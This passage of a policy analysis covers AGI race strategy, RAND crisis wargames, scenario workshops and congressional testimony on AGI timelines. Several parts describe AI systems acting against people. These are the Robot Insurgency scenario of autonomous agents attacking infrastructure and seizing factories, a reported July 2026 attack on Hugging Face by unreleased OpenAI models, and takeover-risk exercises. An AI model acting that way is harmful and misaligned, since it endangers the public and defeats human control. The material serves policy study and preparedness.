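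AGI could change this only if its owner could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, without being able to rehearse the operation. If the rival had 100 weapons and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Even if AGI raised the chance for each weapon to 99.99 per cent, there would still be a 1 per cent risk of losing a city, and the attacker could not reliably know whether the figures were right. The defender could also add decoys, which cost much less than weapons.

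Someone can always reply that superintelligence would find a way. Fearon calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy protects against it, and racing to build it would be foolish too, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He suggests starting with what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a general's private coin toss or make a large organisation adopt a new weapon without thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

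This is a strong argument against the idea that the loser of a race would be at the winner's mercy, but it doesn't cover every advantage of coming first. An American government could accept everything Fearon says about invasion and still want to win the race. Fearon concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. A first mover might also gain a lasting economic lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish leads that fade from leads that reinforce themselves, and warns that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that favour the leader.

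Mueller's essay is about the danger, also on Mitre's list, that fear of a rival's AGI could lead a country to attack first. This could happen even if Fearon is right. Mueller describes three ways to discourage such an attack: protect the targets, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance and rewards. He also points out that China may not want to stop American progress. It could let American companies do the expensive work, copy the results and try to put them to better use.

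### Riding out the transition

Mueller and David Frelinger turned these ideas into a strategy in April 2026, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They ask the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival had less to gain by attacking it, and develop defences against new military uses of AI. The strategy doesn't aim to speed up or slow down AI progress.

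On a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller compared the task to shooting the rapids. The crew has to reach the end, but the river largely determines its speed and nobody has mapped the rocks. He thinks governments have limited ability to steer AI, and that many discussions of the race wrongly assume they can choose its speed and direction. The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s, their weapons were much more likely to survive one, so leaders could wait in a crisis.

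Another RAND researcher, Michael Mazarr, makes a similar case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He is responding to a proposal by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that great powers deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Rideout is a sensible reply to Aschenbrenner because a country could follow it whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2045, and most of the protections would be useful against ordinary spies and hackers. But in the history it recounts, the superpowers took more than a decade to make their nuclear forces able to survive an attack. If *AI 2027* is even roughly right about how fast AI will advance, America would have to protect its AI industry in a small fraction of that time. Protection also costs money and can slow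 research, so companies will be reluctant to adopt it if they think they are in a close race.

### The race as a game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes Aschenbrenner's case for racing: both sides might like to stop, but if the US doesn't build advanced AI, China will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

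*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with this game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. The numbers in the table are illustrative. America's payoff comes first in each cell and China's second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
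| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, America gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, America gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by sabotaging. Sabotage is better for America in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Neither country can do better by switching to cooperation alone, because its payoff would drop from 1 to 0.

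The result depends on the payoff of 4 for getting ahead of a cooperative rival. If first-mover advantage were smaller and that payoff were only 2, America would prefer to cooperate with a cooperative China, which would give it 3. It would still sabotage a China that sabotaged. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. With these numbers, America should cooperate if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits earlier researchers with arguing that the AI race is a trust dilemma because racing makes a war or a loss of control over AI more likely.

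A shared danger would have the same effect. If sabotage by either country exposed both to a risk that lowered each one's payoff by 2, the payoff of 4 would again become 2, and mutual cooperation would be stable. Root adds risks of this kind at the end of his analysis and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. He also adds "wonder weapons", the chance to strike first, and repeated play, all of which make the race worse. The result for repeated play is more surprising, because in many games repetition helps by letting players punish a cheat in the next round.

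RAND had published a related model the year before in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Countries speed up when they think the first-mover advantage is greater than the risks. When they think the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still speed up.

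Officials cannot use either model to determine which game America and China are playing, because the answer depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. The models are still useful for locating the disagreement. Aschenbrenner thinks the prize for coming first is enormous, Fearon thinks it is much smaller, and Brundage thinks the shared danger is large. If either Fearon or Brundage is right, the problem becomes one of trust, which governments can work on through verification. Brundage would begin by tracking the specialised chips that train leading models. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments can control AI by treaty, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military systems recognisable.

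### Does it matter that the replies leave the date alone?

Fearon writes that his arguments do not depend critically on when AGI arrives. Mueller gives a rough date but considers leaders' expectations more important, and Rideout is meant to work however fast AI improves. This division of labour is partly sound, because a specialist in deterrence has no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve, just as Aschenbrenner had none of how submarines survive a nuclear attack. If coming first brings little advantage, a crash programme is a bad idea in both 2027 and 2045, and an official can conclude this without deciding which timeline is right.

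But the advantage of leading in AI depends partly on how fast research moves. If America is six months ahead of China, its lead equals half a year of research at the ordinary rate of progress. If automated research runs ten times as fast, the same lead equals five years. Fearon's argument depends on rivals having time to respond, by adding decoys or moving their missiles, and he accepts that delays could matter in a conventional war. A very fast jump in AI, which is the central claim of *AI 2027*, would test that part of his argument most. In their replies, strategists write much less about such a jump than about nuclear weapons.

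When officials expect AGI to arrive also affects what they are willing to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in RAND's crisis games based their recommendations on how much time they thought they had. Fearon himself expects shorter timelines to be more destabilising, because they make panicked responses more likely. A reply that disputes only the prize can therefore persuade an official that racing is unwise but leave them convinced that AGI is two years away, and so under pressure to act quickly.

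## What do games about the arrival of AGI teach officials?

A strategy paper can leave the date of AGI open, but players in a think tank's crisis game have a few hours to advise a president who is already dealing with it. The games are good at showing what a government would want in such a crisis but doesn't yet have. They can't show whether or when such a crisis will happen.

### How RAND's "Day After" games work

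RAND researchers first used the Day After method on other security problems, and a 2003 RAND book on defence planning describes it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the AGI version. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. They typically play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, though some groups speak from their own experience instead. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. A player representing the Treasury speaks for its interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary.

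A session goes roughly like this:

1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, using invented intelligence reports and news. Players can ask questions. Apart from what the briefing changes, they assume that technology and world politics are much as they are now.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of the government's aims, the courses of action that the players' imaginary staffs have prepared, and the likely results of each.
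3. The story moves forward and the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The expert briefs the players again, and they reconsider.
4. The players recommend a way ahead to the president.
5. The facilitator asks them to judge their earlier decisions in hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

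A notetaker records the questions the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wished somebody had written. The notes include needs that players only implied. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of a scenario and publish an after-action report. For example, if group after group asks who launched an attack, the analysts list faster attribution as a possible government investment.

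Smith and colleagues chose this format because they think AGI's effects are so large and so uncertain that Washington probably won't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and incidents, so they want contingency plans ready for those. They kept the game short so that they could repeat it with many kinds of people.

By October 2025, around the time of the first after-action report, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the games. Those runs added up to more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour session.

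### A Chinese programme and an American claim

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI.

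Players cannot check either claim. Spies might establish that Beijing has committed the money, but the 12-month deadline is also a technical forecast, and the Chinese government could be wrong about it. The American company holds the evidence for its claim and wants something from the government, much like the real companies whose forecasts reach Washington. Players recognised that they had to judge both claims. A player who believed the company might offer guards, electricity and money the same day, while one who thought the threshold was only a high score on a coding test would have reason to send in government testers first.

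Players also meant different things by AGI, which affected how much time they thought the government had. Those who thought AGI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A player who took AGI to mean software about as good as a skilled office worker could accept every fact in the briefing and still think the government had months to test the system and consult allies.

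The more players believed that being first to AGI would bring a lasting lead, the more seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who cared most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those more worried about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

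The players repeated the argument between Aschenbrenner and his critics within a two-hour limit. The briefing contained no new evidence about first-mover advantage, so they had to rely on what they already believed. This makes the game useful for finding out which beliefs matter most. A government that knows its response will depend on first-mover advantage can fund research on it before any crisis. Players also wanted officials to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would bring a durable advantage.

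The groups agreed more about preparation. They wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI in both countries and to have a framework for dealing with the companies. They also debated what was limiting the companies. Players often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw a chance to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Some of this resembles what Anthropic had asked the White House for in March 2025. Players may have thought of these ideas independently, but they were choosing among courses of action that the organisers had drafted, so it is hard to know how much of the advice was their own.

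### Rogue agents, a pandemic and unrest

Robot Insurgency, RAND's scenario about losing control of AI, begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October.

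The best finding is that how the United States should deal with China after an attack depends on who was responsible. Players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to move forces quickly to deter further action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, it would want China in a broad coalition against them. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to work together within days to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so players wanted a much faster way to attribute attacks and a back channel to Beijing that both sides had set up in advance.

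Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They wanted to know what a rogue AI's motives might be and how to talk to it, which shows how little anyone has planned for this. They considered ways of attacking it, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs they discussed what civilians should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

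The scenario is less speculative now than it was in 2025. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, and investigators had to work out that AI agents were responsible, as in the scenario. The real attack was far smaller, and the agents did not take over factories.

In the *Viral Uplift* scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether AI only amplifies existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government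 could justify that after any ordinary pandemic, so it does not need to know when AGI will arrive before acting on this advice.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) combines results from a larger set of games, 26 held between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could eliminate jobs much faster than retraining schemes could respond. They also pointed out that a government that relies on income tax would lose revenue just as more people needed its help. One resulting recommendation is to approve emergency spending in advance and release it when job losses cross a threshold. Most uncertainty-first advice lacks an automatic trigger like this, although the threshold still needs a number.

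A separate RAND synthesis draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Their five scenarios include a cyber crisis and energy problems in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. Both syntheses include a scenario on business and civil society, so they may count some of the same games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven more, played between June 2025 and April 2026. In these, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, first through propaganda and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond, and they saw serious gaps in communication between federal and state governments.

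### Who played

RAND describes its players differently from report to report. The table separates officials who were in government when they played from those who had left, as far as the published descriptions allow.

| Games | Serving officials | Former officials | Other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (4 runs) | Yes, mostly civil servants, with several military officials | Yes, including former deputy secretaries | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
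| Viral Uplift (10 runs) | Senior officials, serving or former not specified | Senior officials, serving or former not specified | Analysts and subject experts |
| Economic and societal impacts (26 games) | None listed | Yes | Business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts, think-tank researchers |
| Societal Warfare (7 games) | None listed | Yes | Law students, academics, RAND researchers |

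Robot Insurgency is the only one of these for which RAND gives a detailed breakdown of the players, but it counts serving and former officials together. Current or former principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the other 33. Eleven of the 17 were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one person with government experience and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. So the fact that players reached a finding "in all exercises" does not necessarily mean that groups of officials reached it in all four.

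Whether the players are former or serving officials affects a game's influence as well as the quality of its advice. A former deputy secretary knows how the government works in a crisis and may speak more freely than someone still in the job. But a serving official can go back to the office and ask whether a plan exists. The serving officials in Robot Insurgency came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, which is a good range. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's European games also drew senior policymakers.

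Neither group is a random sample. RAND began with people whose offices dealt with AI policy or might have to deal with AGI, then followed recommendations and invited policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. This makes sense for getting a good discussion, but officials who think AGI is nonsense were probably less likely to attend, and their objections are the ones a designer most needs to hear.

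### Longer games

A two-hour crisis game leaves out most of what happens as countries build AGI and adapt to it. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about that longer period. Players make decisions for national leaders who are developing AGI and introducing it into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami suits the question Mitre and Stokes raised about adoption, because a country can build AGI and still use it badly. Two Moonshots suits it less well because it ends before anyone has had time to use AGI.

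Intelligence Rising is older than RAND's AGI games. It began in 2018 as an unstructured role-play, and designers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State turned it into a game with rules. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions for different audiences, including an online game and an educational board game. The game typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The teams compete to develop "radically transformative AI", a phrase the designers use instead of AGI.

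Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in all, or about four and a half hours each. Several patterns kept recurring:

- Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- Teams stole one another's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game.
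- Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so no single winner took everything.
- When one side did fall behind, it often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system.
- Cooperation usually required a government to step in, and players often deceived one another even after they had signed an agreement.

These patterns suggest problems that a treaty would have to solve, but players were partly responding to the designers' rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Whether export controls have that effect is disputed. A moderator who thought they discouraged an invasion could have taught players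 the opposite lesson with the same game.

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise, which starts much later in AI development than RAND's do. One version begins about nine months before superintelligence, so China has little time to catch up in computing power. It also has little to offer an American government that is ahead and willing to accept some risk of an AI takeover. When America proposed a deal, China was content with almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more aggressively. But the starting date also strongly influenced the result, because with three years China could have built chip factories, found allies or concealed a programme of its own. Any lesson about bargaining with China drawn from this game therefore depends on a short timeline that the players never got to question.

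### Five futures in Ottawa

One workshop did include a future without AGI. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, met in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended for the day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five possible worlds of 2030 that they discussed:

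- AI has stalled. The technology is barely better than today's, but many more people and organisations use it.
- AI is close to human level without reaching it. People can mostly control it, but society depends on it heavily.
- Two or more superintelligent systems exist, and their owners, whether companies or states, can control them.
- One superintelligent system exists, and its owner can control it.
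- One or more superintelligent systems exist, and nobody can control them.

The stall group concluded that even if AI stopped improving, the spread of existing AI would change national security through cheaper cybercrime, unrest over lost jobs, and infrastructure that depends on a few systems. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption matters more than invention. The conclusion also gives officials who doubt the companies' forecasts something to do, which a game that begins with AGI does not.

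The organisers chose the five futures to draw attention to neglected risks, so the fact that three involve superintelligence is not an estimate of how likely it is. They did call a stall unlikely. They mainly recommend that governments start preparing now for a range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They base the five-year figure on evidence from outside the workshop, namely the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the stated views of scientific experts. Company forecasts are part of the background too. The bibliography includes Anthropic's submission to the White House and a blog post by Altman, and the description of the fastest trajectory borrows Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a data centre". Officials therefore encountered a company leader's idea as one of several possibilities, including a stall.

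Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their advice into "no regrets" steps, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which are needed only in particular ones. They suggest starting both now because the costs are "relatively modest" compared with the dangers. That may be true of emergency plans and incident reporting, but it is much less obvious for some of the bets, such as an international agreement that could halt work on superintelligence, or limits on how far societies automate. To choose among those bets, officials would need probabilities, which a set of scenarios does not provide.

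### Can a game support a forecast?

The organisers of RAND's and the AI Futures Project's games decide before play begins that very powerful AI is here or nearly here. The scenario would include it whether the real date was 2027 or 2070, so playing Two Moonshots gives an official no reason to change an estimate of when AGI will arrive, however many times RAND runs the game. Smith and colleagues are clear that AGI remains hypothetical. They set their games 12 to 18 months ahead to explore a short-term crisis, not because they had forecast one.

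But a player could easily come away expecting AGI sooner. Someone who has spent an afternoon arguing with a former deputy secretary about a Chinese AGI programme, using realistic intelligence reports, may find AGI easier to take seriously. That would help an official who had never considered it, but it could lead one who already expected AGI next year to treat the game as evidence for a poorly supported belief.

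The organisers' choices also produce some of the findings about what governments need. In Robot Insurgency they withheld the attacker's identity, and every group wanted better attribution. In Two Moonshots they gave players a technical claim with no way to test it, and players wanted ways to test such claims. These requests are reasonable, but they are weak evidence that attribution is more urgent than, say, protecting laboratories from theft, because players in a scenario about a stolen model would probably have asked for that protection.

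Games provide weaker evidence for other findings. In Societal Warfare, RAND reports that hostile propaganda succeeded because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. But no member of the public received any propaganda. Former officials, law students and researchers judged how Americans would react. They might be right, but a survey or an experiment with ordinary people would be much better evidence.

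Games are more convincing when they reveal a conflict between plans that looked compatible on paper. One agency can plan for a Chinese cyberattack and another for a rogue AI, and both plans may look sound until a group has to carry them out in the same week without knowing which crisis it is in. Players in Robot Insurgency found this problem by working through the options, and it would be a problem however likely such an attack is. Disagreements among players are useful in the same way. If experienced people can't agree on whether civilians should smash dangerous robots, the government should decide before it has to broadcast instructions.

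### Do games change minds or policy?

Researchers could measure what a game teaches by asking players the same questions before and after it. Suppose 30 officials put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20 per cent on average before a game and 35 per cent after it. Another 30 spend the same two hours reading a briefing on AI, and their average rises from 20 to 30 per cent. The game would have raised the average by about 5 points more than the briefing did. Another survey six months later would show whether the change lasted. The surveys should also ask about preparation, because a good game would make players more willing to write plans without changing when they expect AGI.

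No published survey appears to measure whether any of these games changed players' beliefs. RAND's facilitators ask players to reconsider their decisions at the end, but this doesn't measure a change in belief. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described an evaluation of Intelligence Rising's players as forthcoming. Their paper relies on the recollections of the three people who led the games, which an independent specialist collected.

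Those recollections do contain the clearest account of anyone changing their mind. The facilitators became much more worried that a race could lead to war. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese "win", especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But they had run dozens of games over nearly four years while real AI was improving rapidly, so it is hard to separate the games' effect from that of the news. Another reason for caution is that one of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which gives its designers a reason to notice when it succeeds.

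The evidence that these games affect policy is also weak, since none of the published accounts traces a law, a budget or a government plan to a session. Some recommendations resemble things that governments were already doing. For example, players wanted a channel to Beijing, and American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026, but nothing published connects the two. A game could still influence an official privately, for example by prompting them to order a review, but this would be hard for an outsider to detect.

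The designers have a fair reply to part of this criticism. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and a fire drill doesn't need a forecast of when the building will burn. If a game leads an agency to discover that it has no way to reach an AI company at night, the game is worth the two hours even if AGI never comes. But people can check whether a game improved preparedness. A year after a session, RAND could ask whether any player's agency had written one of the missing playbooks. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials who had played Robot Insurgency could also have said whether it helped them.

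Girven also calls the games a "growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI, a claim that is harder to defend. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, so differences between the four groups may reflect those changes as well as the players. For the synthesis on economic and societal impacts, an internal AI tool combined the notes from 26 games before researchers reviewed the result. That is a reasonable way to handle a lot of text, but a tool that looks for common themes can miss an objection raised by only one player.

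Researchers also disagree about whether the day after is the right day to practise for. Smith and colleagues expect governments to learn from crises. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that once a superintelligent AI has escaped human control, it is most likely too late to stop it, so prevention is far safer than response. If the first serious incident is limited, as the one in July 2026 was, RAND's emphasis on response makes sense, and governments can use each incident to improve the next plan. If the first serious incident leaves no chance to recover, officials would learn more from spending the two hours on the months before it. RAND's backcasting covers those months, but only at the end of some sessions.

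RAND's plans for Robot Insurgency could produce better evidence. Smith and colleagues propose letting future players attribute the attack quickly, or strengthening the scenario's critical infrastructure before the attack begins. If RAND assigned groups at random to the old and new versions, it could compare their decisions. If groups with rapid attribution still failed to agree on how to treat China, the government would have a reason to spend less on identifying the attacker and more on deciding how to respond once it knows who the attacker is.

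## What have think-tank witnesses told Congress about timelines?

Think-tank witnesses have mostly told Congress what AI companies believe about timelines and added a weaker claim of their own, but some members have still treated their testimony as giving a deadline. A statement that the companies expect AGI by 2030 is a claim about the companies, and it would be true even if AGI never came. It can justify some laws by itself, because a company that thinks it is close to AGI may take risks to get there first, even if it is mistaken. To give Congress a deadline, a witness would have to claim that AGI itself may well arrive by 2030.

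This section compares hearings at which a think-tank witness discussed very powerful AI or answered a question about AGI, and for which a written statement, transcript or press report preserves the wording. These hearings are a poor guide to how often Congress discusses AGI, because a committee that invites former OpenAI staff or a founder of Anthropic already wants to hear about it. Many hearings on narrower subjects are left out, such as the April 2025 session on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had witnesses from three think tanks (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). The detailed statements all date from before July 2025, so they don't show how witnesses responded to the events of 2026.

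### 2023: a warning without a date

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His written statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), did not mention AGI or quote any company's forecast. Its only future date was 2030, the year by which China's government wanted to lead the world in AI.

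Matheny instead based his argument on the speed of progress. He thought AI was advancing faster than government could change its policies and organisations, and that people could use it to develop new cyber weapons, spread disinformation on a large scale and design advanced biological weapons. He suggested eight actions that a senator could support without having an opinion about AGI, including tracking where high-performance AI hardware goes, considering a regulatory framework, giving private-sector experts short government appointments, and spending more on biodefence.

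He focused on the same dangers in April, when he testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. According to RAND's overview of that testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he worried most about cyber and biological weapons for which the country has no reliable defences. He thought the AI models behind them would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

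That July, a member of Congress, rather than a witness, brought up a company leader's timeline for AGI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that Elon Musk had told Representative Mike Gallagher that AGI was five or six years away. Khanna said the timeline had surprised him, and he asked the witnesses for theirs. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) called five years "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the software company DataRobot agreed, saying it was "obviously not five years". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who later co-wrote the proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage, called AGI a "distraction" from using the AI that already existed.

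Kitchen is the clearest example of a sceptical think-tank witness, but Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* reports neither a reason for his answer nor a date of his own. Members therefore had to weigh his opinion against Musk's without support for either. Musk's forecast was for 2028 or 2029, so Kitchen could still be right, but AI has improved enough since 2023 that this seems less likely than it did then.

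Think tanks also spoke at the Senate's AI Insight Forums, which were not committee hearings. In its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, used an investor's phrase for AGI, "God-like AI". It discussed how such a system "could hypothetically" wipe out humanity, examining a possibility that others had raised.

### Toner's account of what insiders believe

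Helen Toner of CSET testified to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 17 September 2024, ten months after she left OpenAI's board. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she argued that people inside and outside the leading AI companies disagreed most about AGI. She said that people in policy circles often dismissed it as science fiction or marketing, while scientists and engineers at the companies were entirely serious about building it. By her account, many of them thought they could do so within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

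Toner was reporting other people's beliefs, and she cited no survey, relying instead on her time on the board and her contacts in the industry. She was well placed to know what people there thought, but a senator could not tell whether "some" meant a handful of engineers or a third of the staff. In the next sentence she made her own claim, that human-level AI in the next decade or two was "a real possibility" that required preparation now. She did not endorse the shorter range herself. She also wrote that she did not know how long there was to prepare, and that researchers had no agreed way to measure progress towards AGI.

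Toner asked for six things:

- transparency rules for companies that develop high-stakes AI
- research on measuring AI and making it safe
- independent audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical expertise in government
- clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm

She argued that these would also help with existing problems, so the case for them did not depend on the short estimates. She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly or slowly, depending on how AI developed.

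Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, made the short estimate more prominent before Toner spoke. He said in his opening remarks that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He also mentioned 10 or 20 years, so he had probably read her statement. But he did not say that the shorter prediction came from some people inside a few companies, and "latest" made it sound like an update to the longer range, whereas Toner had presented the two as competing opinions.

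William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher on the panel, thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. At the end of the hearing, he explained that he was concerned because he saw at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, though he added that it would probably take longer. Someone who remembered only "three years" would have mistaken an unlikely but frightening outcome for his main forecast.

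Saunders was answering the question of when AI would be as smart as people, which Blumenthal called "the 64 billion question". Toner, the only witness from a think tank, gave no date. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at Hugging Face, said she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence, and suggested building AI for specific tasks so that researchers could test it more rigorously. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, thought the answer might not matter much. He worked on bias, elections and harm to children, but had found that researchers who feared human extinction wanted almost the same laws as he did.

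Blumenthal agreed with Harris. He then said he would not believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years, because the consequences of getting it wrong were so disastrous. Those consequences are a good reason to prepare early, but they aren't evidence about when AGI will come. He had repeated a forecast of early AGI without questioning it, and he would have rejected a reassuring one.

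Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, got a more useful answer by asking whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong, as she thought they might well be. This is probably the best use of a company's forecast in any of these hearings. A company that says it may build AGI soon should have safety measures to match, and Congress can hold it to that without deciding whether the forecast is sound.

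The other five senators who asked questions focused mostly on current problems. They asked about privacy, election deepfakes, payment for journalists, licensing and whether the government could hire enough experts. Only Marsha Blackburn mentioned AGI, when she asked about the difference between systems that think and systems that act.

The hearing still changed how some people talked about AGI. An opinion article in Time the following month quoted Toner's remarks and Blumenthal's "one to three years", and called AGI "an impending reality", which was a stronger claim than any Toner had made. Near the end, the article acknowledged that nobody knows how long is left.

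### Mitre's hypothetical and Toner's shorter range

On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. In his written statement, he said that leading laboratories were "in hot pursuit of AGI", which describes their goal. He called the timing "uncertain and hotly debated", and the only source he cited for the debate was an article in The Atlantic, "The AI Boom Has an Expiration Date". He himself said that AGI is plausible. He did not quote any company's forecast, although several were available.

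Mitre used the example of a company offering the government a million elite programmers "in the next few years", so senators who had never considered a short timeline had to imagine one. He did not predict that this would happen or give a probability. The example is effective because the government would have to respond to such an announcement before it knew whether the claim was true. His statement asked only that his five problems serve as a check on the next National Defense Strategy, and it proposed no law or budget.

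The Washington Times (2025) opened its account by saying that RAND had told lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of AI "wonder weapons". These weapons were one of Mitre's five problems, and the newspaper quoted him as saying only that AGI "might" produce them. A reader who stopped at the opening would have thought RAND was predicting such a weapon.

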